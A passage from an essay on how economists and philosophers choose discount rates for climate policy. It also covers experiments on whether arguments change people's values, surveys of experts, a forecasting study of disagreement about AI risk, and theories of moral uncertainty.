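But no generation can bind the next. People alive in 2126 will give themselves full weight and spend some of what people in 2026 wanted them to pass on. If people in 2026 expect this, they will adjust how much they leave. Drawing on work by the economists Phelps and Pollak, Arrow says that the generations will end up saving roughly as if a single planner had discounted at a constant rate, even though none of them discounts in that way. He takes this as a foundation for a positive ρ. His argument seems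 better as a prediction of what generations will do than as a guide to what a planner ought to do, since each generation would like the later ones to save more.

Dasgupta objects that a person may favour herself in her private decisions, but a public official should not bring such preferences to her work. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek describe a reply from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. An official should not favour her own children, but everyone now alive is collectively the parent of the whole next generation, so they may have more reason to care about that generation than about more distant descendants. Mogensen accepts that distance in the family tree, rather than distance in time, is what ultimately matters on this view.

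Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is another symbol for ρ), suggests that moral philosophers agree so widely on a ρ of zero because they have neglected reasons of this kind. He also discusses Parfit's objection that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. A mother may pay for her own child's schooling and not a stranger's, but she may not poison the stranger's well to save money for the fees. The objection matters for climate policy because people who emit carbon dioxide harm their descendants rather than merely failing to help them. Dasgupta likewise thinks that rich countries have a particular duty to future people in poor countries because rich countries have caused so much of the warming.

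### Discounting for the risk that a policy makes no difference

Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty leads to a different defence of discounting, the allowance for outside shocks that Mintz-Woo would add to ρ. It covers only events that would make the choice of policy irrelevant. The probability of such an event must not depend on the policy, and everything after it must be equally good or bad whichever policy planners chose. An asteroid that wipes out humanity meets both conditions for most climate policies, but a plague does not, because the number of people it kills may depend on how large a population earlier policies have left.

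Mintz-Woo gives a rough estimate for climate policy. He adopts Stern's 0.1% a year for extinction, then adds 0.01% for the possibility that humanity leaves the Earth and another 0.01% for the possibility that people stay but live in a way the climate no longer affects, perhaps under domes. The total is 0.12% a year. He calls these figures tentative, and his principle does not depend on them.

Parfit objected that discounting for probability misstates our moral view, since it suggests that distant harms matter less when we only mean that they are less likely. Mintz-Woo replies that if a coin toss pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails, one can value the bet at £5 without thinking that the £10 is worth less. Broome would prefer planners to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability and a value. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but planners would then have to give human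 extinction a numerical value. If they discount instead, they need to know only that extinction would be equally bad under every policy.

This defence is convincing, but it supports only a very low rate. At 0.12% a year, welfare a century from now keeps 89% of its weight. Justifying 3% in the same way would require believing in a 95% chance that by 2126 nothing we do about the climate will matter. The defence also does not justify pure time preference, so Sidgwick could have accepted it.

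### Stern and Nordhaus on climate change

In October 2006 the British economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change that called for strong, immediate action. Dasgupta puts the cost of his proposals at about 2% of rich countries' output a year. The American economist William Nordhaus had recommended a much slower start in 1994. He thought it fairer and more efficient to invest first in machines, buildings and people's skills, especially in poor countries, and to tighten controls on carbon gradually over the following decades.

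Dasgupta argues, with good evidence, that Stern reached his conclusion because of his weights and not, as press reports suggested, because of new climate science. In 1992 the economist William Cline used weights close to Stern's with much older science and also recommended aggressive action. Nordhaus later put Stern's ρ and γ into his own climate model, and Dasgupta says the results confirmed that the weights explained the difference.

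Stern set ρ at 0.1% and γ at 1, and expected consumption to grow by 1.3% a year. By the Ramsey equation, his social discount rate was 1.4%. In 1994 Nordhaus had used the same γ but set ρ at 3%, which gives a rate of 4.3% with the same growth. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth up to about $247,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about $13,600 at Nordhaus's.

Readers often compare Stern's ρ with Nordhaus's r, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Mintz-Woo (2021) warns against this mistake in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*. He puts Nordhaus's r between 4% and 6%, which should be compared with Stern's r of 1.4%, almost all of which comes from growth. A high r doesn't require a ρ of 3%. If ρ is 1.5%, γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year, r is 5.5%, and the same damage is worth only about $4,100 today.

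Nordhaus and Stern also argued about γ. Beard and Kaczmarek quote a 2007 exchange in which Nordhaus criticised low values because they make a planner pay little attention to whether future people will be richer. Stern and his colleague Taylor replied with a version of Okun's leaky bucket. If γ is 3, it is worth transferring money from one person to another who has a fifth as much, even if more than 99% of it leaks away. They asked whether Nordhaus wanted huge transfers from rich to poor people today.

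This was a fair challenge, since the same γ applies to both cases. Thomas Schelling had made a similar point against people who wanted costly action on climate change. He argued that rich countries give very little foreign aid, so it is odd for them to claim such concern for people in poor countries a century from now. Dasgupta answers that rich countries are responsible for much of the warming, whereas poverty today has many causes, including bad government, that outsiders can do little about. That answer may justify helping future people first, but it relies on responsibility, which neither γ nor ρ represents.

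### Whether market rates avoid a value judgement

*Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency* (1996), a chapter by Arrow and five other economists for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, distinguished two ways of choosing a discount rate. The prescriptive approach starts from ethics and usually leads to a low or zero ρ. The descriptive approach starts from how people behave, and especially from the returns they get on investments. Stern took the prescriptive approach to ρ, while Nordhaus took the descriptive approach and chose values of ρ and γ that fit market interest rates, growth and saving.

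Mintz-Woo reports that economists prefer the descriptive approach because they see no general way to show that their own preferences are better than other people's, think people should decide for themselves what is good for them, and can at least measure preferences. Dasgupta calls Nordhaus's approach democratic for similar reasons. Broome replied that democracy requires debate and deliberation as well as voting, and Dasgupta doubted that taxpayers would agree that they neither debate nor deliberate.

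But an economist inferring ρ from market rates must first decide which rate to use. Short-term American government debt returned an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while a 1972 government study estimated the return on corporate investment at 10%. Arrow thinks risk is the main reason for such differences. Choosing a low-risk rate might be a technical decision, but it would already undermine the claim that descriptive rates have to be high.

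Even the right market rate would not be enough to determine ρ. Suppose that rate is 4.3% and consumption grows by 1.3% a year. The Ramsey equation then holds if ρ is 3% and γ is 1, but also if ρ is 1.7% and γ is 2, or if ρ is 0.4% and γ is 3. Choosing among these pairs requires separate evidence about γ. That evidence usually comes from how people spread spending over their own lives, which may be a poor guide to how they would weigh their welfare against a stranger's.

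Market returns also leave out the damage that climate policy is meant to prevent. A coal-fired power station can earn its owners a profit even if it does more harm than good. People who will live in 2126 do not trade in today's markets either. Mintz-Woo thinks that both approaches are attempts at impartiality, but the descriptive approach is impartial between the preferences of people alive now, and the prescriptive approach between benefits at different times. Choosing between these kinds of impartiality is itself a value judgement, so Nordhaus did not avoid making one by using market data.

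Every planner should accept one point from the descriptive approach. If other investments return 4.3%, $13,600 invested today will grow to $1 million in a hundred years. Spending $100,000 today to prevent damage that such a fund could pay for seems wasteful. The comparison assumes that someone sets up the fund, that no generation spends it early, and that money can make up for the damage. If all three assumptions hold, future people are better off with the fund, whatever ρ is.

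Dasgupta explains how a planner can allow for this without using the market return as her discount rate. The planner discounts at the rate her own weights imply, but charges a project extra for any private investment it displaces. Suppose capital returns 5%, people save a fifth of output, and her r is 2.5%. She then counts the loss of a pound of private investment as £2.67, the value at her rate of the growing stream of consumption it would have produced. If a fifth of the project's cost comes out of investment and the rest out of consumption, each pound of cost counts as about £1.33. She needs facts about markets for this calculation, but they do not determine her ρ.

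### Dasgupta's savings objection

Dasgupta agreed with Stern about ρ but thought that γ = 1 was bad ethics. He tested it by asking how much a country with Stern's weights should save. In his model, a country's output is a fixed return, r, on all its wealth, which includes people's skills and natural resources as well as machines. On the best plan, the social discount rate equals this return. If it were lower, people could raise total welfare by saving more, and if it were higher, they could do so by saving less. By the Ramsey equation, consumption should therefore grow at the rate g = (r − ρ)/γ. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, so a country with wealth W must save gW a year out of an output of rW. The share of output it saves is

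s = g/r = (r − ρ)/(γr)

With a return of 4% and Stern's weights, this share is 97.5%. A family that earns £30,000 a year would have to live on £750, and its spending would take about 95 years to return to £30,000. The plan is so harsh because, with γ = 1, a loss to poor people today counts for no more than an equal proportional gain to their much richer descendants.

Stern replied that Dasgupta's model was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but said that a simple model shows which weight is responsible for which result, while one cannot tell this from a large computer model. He also thought that ethical principles should give reasonable advice in possible worlds as well as in the actual one. On that view, Stern cannot answer the objection by pointing out that he asked for only 2% of output.

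The economist Brad DeLong objected more specifically that Dasgupta had left out technological progress. If new technology will make later generations richer anyway, people today have less reason to save for them. Suppose that it raises consumption by 1.3% a year in the long run, and that a third of output goes to the owners of capital. With Stern's weights, people should build up capital until its return falls to 1.4%, at which point capital is worth about 24 years' output. Keeping it growing by 1.3% a year then takes about 31% of output, which is high but not absurd, though people would have to save more while building up the capital.

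Dasgupta replied that his model already covers technology, because he counts knowledge as part of wealth and people have to invest to produce it. That is partly true, but a country also benefits from knowledge that other people paid for. The 97.5% figure therefore depends heavily on the model. His objection still shows that a planner who sets both ρ and γ low must be willing to ask people to save a great deal for others who will be richer than they are.

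His own solution was to keep ρ near zero and raise γ to between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher. The table compares this with the other proposals. The columns for r and damage assume growth of 1.3% a year, and the last column uses Dasgupta's savings model with a return of 4%.

| Proposal | ρ | γ | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years | Share of output to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
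| Stern, 2006 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $247,000 | 97.5% |
| Cline, 1992 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | $142,000 | 67% |
| Dasgupta, with γ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.6% | $74,000 | 50% |
| Arrow | 1% | 1.5 | 2.95% | $52,000 | 50% |
| Dasgupta, with γ = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.9% | $20,000 | 33% |
| Nordhaus, 1994 | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $14,000 | 25% |

Someone can therefore agree with Sidgwick and Ramsey that dates do not matter and still give damage in a hundred years nearly as little weight as Nordhaus did. But Dasgupta and Nordhaus arrive at similar weights only if people keep getting richer. If climate change makes future people poorer than we are, a high γ gives their losses more weight than ours, whereas a high ρ still gives them less. This is partly why Dasgupta prefers to raise γ.

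A γ of 3 has consequences many people will dislike. Dasgupta compares a person who lives on $360 a year with one who lives on $36,000. If γ is 2, taking 1% from the poorer person is as bad as taking 50% from the richer one. If γ is 3, it is as bad as taking 93%, which would leave the richer person with about $2,520. Dasgupta warns that our reactions to such cases may reflect worries about incentives, so he gives more weight to the savings test. He also suspects that many of these puzzles arise because economists use the same γ at every level of consumption.

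### Whether moral theory can supply the numbers

Dasgupta accused Cline and Stern of inconsistency because they took ρ from moral philosophers and γ from estimates of how consumers behave. Basing γ on consumers' behaviour is partly defensible, since that behaviour is some evidence of how much good an extra pound does them. But γ also reflects how much a planner should care about inequality between different people, which consumers' behaviour does not show.

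Mintz-Woo draws the broader conclusion from the charge that moral philosophers should not choose ρ. He argues that if they should choose ρ, then to be consistent they should also choose γ, but it is implausible that they know whether γ is 1.5 or 2. He notes that Frej Klem Thomsen has suggested reversing the argument, so that anyone who thinks economists without philosophical training should not choose ρ must say the same about γ.

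Mintz-Woo mainly argues that moral theory supports only a few "critical values". One can argue from impartiality that ρ should be exactly zero, or from a principle of always helping the worst-off that γ should be infinite, but no moral principle implies that γ is 2. He worries that philosophers favour a ρ of zero partly because it is the kind of answer their methods can produce. He would give more weight to the judgement of people who have worked with these numbers and know the effects of changing them.

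He is right that nobody has derived a γ of 2 from a moral principle. But he counts only arguments from moral principles as moral theory, and people in this dispute have also argued from cases. The savings test gives anyone who finds a 97.5% saving rate unacceptable a reason to reject Stern's pair of weights, at least within Dasgupta's model. The leaky bucket may persuade her that γ should be below 3. Such arguments can narrow the range of weights she finds acceptable, even if they never pick out a single number. The case for relying on experienced economists is also weaker than it looks. They know better than most people what a given ρ implies, but they may have no special insight into whether those implications are acceptable, and surveys show that they disagree with each other.

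### What changed people's numbers

Some discount rates in this dispute have changed for reasons other than an argument about values. From 1972 the United States government required public investments to earn 10% a year, and in 1992 it lowered this to 7%. At 10%, a dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth less than one cent today, and at 7% it is worth about three. Arrow attributes both rates to studies of what corporate investment earned, and mentions neither an ethical argument nor a change of government. On his account, new measurements changed the rate, but only because officials had already chosen corporate returns as their standard. Arrow thought both rates were indefensible even on descriptive grounds, because corporate returns include a reward for taking risks.

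Stern's γ also changed. In 1976 he estimated it at 2 from British income tax rates, but in 2006 he used 1, which Dasgupta says he based on consumer behaviour. With the earlier γ, the discount rate in his review would have been 2.7% instead of 1.4%, and $1 million of damage in a hundred years would have been worth about $67,000 today instead of $247,000. The choice between tax rates and household spending as evidence can therefore make a large difference. Since Stern's two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence, the change doesn't show that he had come to care less about inequality.

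Nordhaus used a γ of 1 in 1994, and by 2007 he was arguing for a relatively high γ. Because he wants r to match market returns, he has to lower ρ whenever he raises γ, so a change in his ρ may not reflect a change in how much he cares about the future. At 1.3% growth, raising γ from 1 to 2 would lower ρ from 3% to 1.7% and leave r at 4.3%. Someone who noticed only the lower ρ might think philosophers had persuaded him, but he would still place the same value on damage in 2126.

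An argument about values does seem to have influenced Arrow. He found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but calculated that this would require people to save two thirds of their income or more. He then gave up strict equality because he was surer that nobody may demand so much of one generation. He still wanted to treat generations alike, and kept part of that idea in his proposal that each generation should weigh all later ones equally. Not all his fellow authors on the climate panel followed him, and he said his discussions with them had been very clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement".

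## Experiments and surveys on whether argument changes values

Ayer thought that people who agree about the facts have nothing left to argue about except consistency. Rawls thought they could go on adjusting their principles and judgements to fit each other. Neither ran an experiment to test his account of how people argue. Economists and psychologists have since run several, and other researchers have surveyed experts on discounting to find out what they think after decades of argument.

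In an early case from 1952, Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage a pair of choices between gambles at a conference in Paris. Savage's answers violated the independence axiom, although his own theory included a version of it. On reflection he changed his answers and said he had corrected an error. He admitted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be mistaken, but he thought that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

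### Showing people that they have broken an axiom

Savage and other defenders of expected utility predicted that most people would revise their choices, as he did, once someone pointed out the problem. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, was one of the first to test this. He gave people decisions designed to make them break the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. People often did so in experiments of this kind, but some violations remained. The changes are also hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, suspect that people may give in out of embarrassment when an expert on decisions explains a rule to them.

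In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 participants answer a version of Allais's problem and then read an argument against their answer. Those who had violated the independence axiom read Savage's argument for it, and the others read Allais's argument against it. Few people changed their answers, and violating the axiom was still the most common pattern at the end. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by answering carelessly.

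We cannot tell from either experiment how many people gave up the axiom itself, because the experimenters argued about particular choices without first asking whether people wanted to follow the axiom in general.

### Choosing between a rule and a decision

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices between gambles to follow certain rules. The rules were drawn with coloured circles, each standing for an unknown gamble with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Any decision could be the one that determined their pay. Participants accepted the six axioms on offer about 85% of the time.

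People might accept any rule an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C would choose C over A. Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time.

Participants then chose between gambles that earlier experimenters had used to produce violations. People who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as people who had not. Finally, participants saw each axiom they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table shows what they did. "Dominance" is the axiom that one should take one gamble over another if, for every sum of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum.

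| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people changed both or made new choices that still broke the rule. The percentages are shares of all violations, so someone who broke many rules is counted many times.

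When people resolved a conflict with an axiom, they usually kept the axiom and changed their choices, as Savage had. When they resolved a conflict with one of the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule, so they were not simply obeying whatever rule they were shown. But the overall figure of 47% is misleading for independence, the axiom that people dispute. People changed their choices in only a third of its violations, and changed nothing in almost half.

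Some of those who changed nothing were probably tired. In a version where refusing a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. Others may have thought that a rule can be good in general and still have exceptions, which is a sensible view of a rule they had only just seen, presented as a row of coloured circles.

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the part about independence online with 500 college-educated Americans, and the results are less favourable to Savage. People who had accepted independence and then broken it changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite of independence, the figures were 31% and 22%, so participants were as willing to revise their choices to fit that rule as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck think people pay less attention online, which may explain this result.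 But participants who scored above average on questions with a tempting wrong answer, a common test of careful thinking, were no more likely to change their choices than to drop independence. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. If careful thought led people to independence, one would expect the reverse.

### Arguing on both sides of the same axiom

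Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated Slovic and Tversky's test with 147 people and real money. Each choice was between two gambles with a hundred numbered tickets, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same in both. Savage's argument is that these tickets should therefore not affect the choice, while Allais's is that they reasonably can, for instance because a guaranteed prize is worth more than the sum of its chances.

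At first, 60 people gave answers that violated the independence axiom, and 87 gave answers that respected it. The 60 then read Savage's argument for the axiom, and 32 of them changed to answers that respected it. The 87 read Allais's argument against it, and 33 of them changed to answers that violated it. The total number of people violating the axiom therefore went from 60 to 61.

The kind of violation changed, although the total barely did. People can violate independence in the way Allais defended or in the opposite way, which nobody has defended. Before the arguments, the 60 violations were split fairly evenly between the two. Afterward, 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the other.

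Some people would have changed their answers just because they were answering the same questions twice. But random changes would not produce such a lopsided result, so the arguments must have had an effect. Each person read only one side, but this does not seem to matter much, because in a related experiment people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read one. A test of the same design on time preference gave similar results for stationarity, the principle that delaying two rewards equally should not change which one a person prefers.

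*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that try to separate mistakes from deliberate violations, and most use either Nielsen and Rehbeck's method or the Osnabrück one. The two methods unsurprisingly give different results. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants judged the rule before they saw any cases, and most of them liked it. In Osnabrück, people read the argument while facing a particular choice, so the attractions of breaking the rule were easier to see. In Rawls's method, people work from both rules and particular cases, but the result may depend on which they start with.

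### Arguments for giving to strangers

The gambles in these experiments were for small sums that affected only the person choosing. For a planner, the curvature of the utility function and the rate of time preference concern what we owe to other people, and the experiments closest to that question are about charity.

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should save the child even if it ruins her clothes, and that she has as much reason to save a distant child by giving up something of similar value. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, after registering their predictions and methods in advance. Their version added that nearby victims move us more because we evolved to respond this way, not because distant people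 matter less. They found that the argument persuaded people to donate, and that its effect did not differ significantly from that of a well-tested appeal with a picture of one child in need.

The claim about evolution, like Pigou's remark about a defective "telescopic faculty", explains a preference in a way that makes it look less like a reason. If people give more to distant strangers after reading such an argument, they might also give more weight to people born in 2126.

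But a donation does not show what changed in the donor. She may have noticed that she was treating similar children differently for no reason she could defend, or she may have changed a belief by learning that a small sum can help. A drowning child is also vivid to imagine, so the "rational" appeal may have worked partly by stirring her emotions, as the photograph did. And she may give once without caring more about distant people the next day. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, compare rational, numerical and emotional prompts, and describe the evidence on whether rational appeals affect moral behaviour as still inconclusive.

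### Whether the order of cases affects philosophers

People who argue about weights often compare cases, such as the leaky bucket or a country that saves 97.5% of its output. This assumes that their judgement about a case does not depend much on when or how they encounter it. Professional philosophers should be good at such judgements, if anyone is.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups moral cases in different orders. Some cases were about whether it is worse to cause a harm than to allow it, or to intend a harm than to foresee it. Others were about whether a person deserves more blame when a careless act turns out badly by chance. The order affected all three groups by a similar amount. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

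This last result is the most troubling for Rawls's method. The philosophers may have been doing what he recommended, choosing principles that fit their judgements. If so, their principles reflected an accident of presentation, and they could not tell from the fit that anything was wrong.

In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman used the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. They also used a version of a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In its usual form, one programme is certain to save 200 people and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Many people prefer the certain option, but many prefer the gamble when the same programmes are described by the number who will die. The wording and the order of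 the cases affected philosophers no less than other academics. Making them wait and think about other versions of the case did not reduce these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that familiarity with the cases did not protect them either, and that later studies have confirmed the findings.

The disease problem resembles the choices economists use to measure the curvature of a utility function. A planner who relied on her reactions to the problem would seem risk-averse under one description and risk-seeking under the other. If she saw both descriptions, she could notice this and would then have to decide which reaction to trust.

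Judgements about cases are still worth something. The trolley problem is famous because people find it difficult, and judgements about difficult cases are easy to change. Someone who thinks it outrageous to make a family on £30,000 a year live on £750 would probably still think so if she had heard about the leaky bucket first. But a planner who finds γ = 2 only slightly more attractive than γ = 1.5 has good reason to go through her cases again in another order.

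### What experts on discounting believe

Economists and philosophers who write about discounting have heard most of the arguments about it. If argument led people to agree on how much weight to give the future, their views should be close by now.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The most common answer for ρ was zero, as Ramsey and Sidgwick would have said, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1% because some experts gave much higher rates. The typical expert was therefore closer to Stern's 0.1% than to the 3% Nordhaus used in 1994. For γ, the median was 1 and the mean 1.35.

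The experts also recommended a value of r for benefits without risk. The mean was 2.27% and the median 2%, but answers ranged from 0% to 10%. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth $1 million today at a rate of 0%, but only about $45 at 10%.

Drupp and colleagues also asked which rates the experts would find acceptable, and there they found what they call a surprising degree of consensus. More than three quarters could accept 2%. An earlier version of *Discounting Disentangled* reports that over 90% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

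An expert who accepts 2% may still think it the wrong rate. The difference between 1% and 3% is also large over long periods. The same $1 million of damage is worth about $368,000 at 1% and $50,000 at 3%, so people who agree on that range can still disagree about most climate policies. But the finding is useful to an official who has to choose one rate and wants as few experts as possible to object.

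### Agreeing on a rate for different reasons

Most of these experts did not get their discount rate, r, from the simple Ramsey equation. They also tended to think the rate should depend on both ethics and observed facts such as interest rates, with somewhat more weight on ethics. So two experts who recommend 2% may have reached it in different ways.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put similar questions to 29 philosophers who know the literature on discounting. As a group they also strongly supported 2%. When Nesje and colleagues entered the views of both professions into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, it produced policy recommendations in line with the United Nations' climate targets.

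Despite this agreement, the two professions differed on how to include the ethics of future generations when evaluating climate policy. The philosophers also reasoned differently from one another. One wrote that it is acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are near and dear to us. Mogensen makes this kind of argument, and Sidgwick would have rejected it. The sample is small and consists of philosophers who chose to work on discounting, so we can learn little from it about philosophers in general.

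People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as in Stevenson's wage dispute, but such agreement may not last if circumstances change. Suppose two advisers both expect consumption to grow by 2% a year. The first uses ρ = 0 and γ = 1, and the second uses ρ = 1% and γ = 0.5. By the Ramsey equation, both recommend a discount rate of 2%, so both value $1 million of damage in a hundred years at about $135,000 today.

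Then new research convinces both of them that consumption will shrink by 1% a year. The first adviser's rate falls to −1%, and she now values the damage at about $2.7 million. The second adviser's rate falls to 0.5%, and he values it at about $607,000. They still agree about growth, but for the first time they disagree about policy. They would have found this out sooner if they had argued about ρ and γ, but they had no practical reason to while growth stayed at 2%.

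### A long argument about a fact

People can argue for weeks even about a question of fact and hardly change their minds, so the spread in ρ is not necessarily due to its being a question of value. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recorded a case of this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about threats to humanity. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, most of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

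The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, and the worried group's was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to different expectations about the more distant future and to broad differences in outlook, such as how readily one believes that the world is about to change a great deal. They did not think that the groups had failed to listen to each other, or that they disagreed much about the next few years. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025),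 a later journal article, covers the same exercise, and its subtitle refers to the limits of such collaboration.

One would expect this from people with very different priors and little direct evidence on the question. For now the two groups can only argue about which past events are good guides to the future, and that argument is hardly easier to settle than one about ρ.

It would be unfair to compare the forecasters with the people in Osnabrück, where more than four in ten changed their answers after a short text. The forecasters took part because they already disagreed strongly, and some had spent years thinking about AI, while the people in Osnabrück had probably never thought about independence before. The forecasters' case does show that a stubborn disagreement need not be about ends. Sen would agree that two planners who have argued about discounting for a month without moving cannot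 conclude from this alone that they have reached a basic judgement.

### Whether a change of mind shows who was right

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has suggested a way to use such experiments to judge rationality. By his test, a choice is rational for a person if she is happy to stand by it after hearing what is supposed to be wrong with it. In Osnabrück, 54 people respected the independence axiom both times, even after reading Allais's argument, and 28 broke it both times, even after reading Savage's. Both groups were rational by Gilboa's test, unless some of them did not understand what they had read. The test therefore assesses people's choices rather than the axiom itself, so it does not settle whether a planner ought to respect independence.

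The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that we shouldn't derive standards of this kind from experiments. We use a standard of good reasoning to find out where people go wrong, and we couldn't do that with a standard derived from what people accept. He would leave the choice of standards to philosophical argument. That seems right but incomplete, because the philosophers who would do the arguing are the people whose principles shifted with the order of the cases. They can at least learn about that effect from experiments.

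Hume's followers can accept all these results, since Stevenson said that words can change attitudes. People who believe that there is a correct value of ρ can accept them too, because they would expect argument to help us find it. The results do count against the view that arguing about what people want is pointless. In Osnabrück, the arguments made the pattern that Allais defended more common and the undefended one less common. But of the 65 people who changed their minds about independence there, 32 came to respect it and 33 stopped respecting it, so if there is a right answer, about half of them moved away from it.

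## How to decide when unsure which weights are right

A planner who has heard every argument about pure time preference may still be unsure what the rate, ρ, should be. Suppose she is 10% confident that it should be zero and 90% confident that it should be 3%. She can fund one of two programmes. One produces 100 units of welfare this year. The other produces 1,000 units in a hundred years, for people who are certain to exist and no better off than we are. If ρ is zero, the later programme is ten times as good. If ρ is 3%, its 1,000 units are worth about 50 units today, so it is half as good. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that we are unlikely to settle such questions soon and have to act anyway.

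On Hume's view of ends, the planner's uncertainty about ρ is puzzling. Someone who is 10% confident of rain thinks that it may rain. If nothing makes one value of ρ correct, it is hard to say what the planner thinks may be true.

### What she could be unsure about

Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, turned this puzzle into an argument against non-cognitivism, the view of Ayer and Stevenson that value judgements are attitudes such as desires rather than beliefs. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, summarises the argument before replying to it. Value judgements vary in how confident the person is, how important she thinks the thing is, and how well her confidence survives new information. Desires seem to vary only in strength and in how they change over time. Change over time can represent how well a judgement survives new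 information, but then strength has to represent both confidence and importance. A single number cannot represent both, because they can vary independently. The planner may be almost certain that it matters a little whether people in 2126 have pleasant parks, and only half convinced that it matters enormously whether they govern themselves.

One could add structure by including desires about desires. The strength of her desire to care about self-government would then represent her confidence, and how strongly she desires to care about it, meaning the level of caring she wants to have, would represent its importance. Smith objected that the opposite assignment would work equally well. He also thought that a strong desire to have some desire would always outweigh a weak one, whereas a slight suspicion that something is very important sometimes rightly outweighs certainty about something trivial.

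Several non-cognitivists have tried to explain how people can be unsure about basic values. They could instead deny that anyone ever is, but MacAskill and colleagues call that denial incredible. Lenman suggests that when he wonders whether something is wrong, he is wondering what attitude he would take if he were improved, for instance by being cleverer and fully informed. His confidence is how sure he is of what this improved self would want, and importance is how strongly that self would want it. He is quite sure that his improved self would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether he would want him to marry. The account remains non-cognitivist because calling that self "improved" expresses a desire to follow his advice, and people can disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* (Ridge 2003) gives a similar account and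 mentions the Muggletonians, a sect so suspicious of knowledge that its members might have taken their fully informed selves for devils.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this leaves out the deepest kind of doubt. The planner could be certain that a clever and fully informed version of herself would discount at 3%, and still wonder whether that self would be right. Ridge had admitted that his account has trouble with confidence in one's basic conception of the good, but he doubted that the idea of such confidence makes sense. He later made a person's confidence depend partly on how strongly she wants to follow her ideal adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love gives a person strong new desires, so Ridge's later account absurdly implies that it would make her less sure of her moral judgements.

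Other replies find more structure in the attitudes themselves. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any non-cognitivist theory that might explain how moral words work inside longer sentences, such as "if stealing is wrong, so is helping a thief", can also answer Smith. Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, proposes that moral doubt is a kind of ambivalence, which is greater when the conflicting reasons are stronger and more evenly matched. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Leontius badly wants to look at some corpses he passes, but is also disgusted and covers his eyes. His two desires might cancel out on a single scale from dislike to liking, yet he is not indifferent. Makins draws on the work of psychologists, who have had a way of measuring the two sides separately since 1972.

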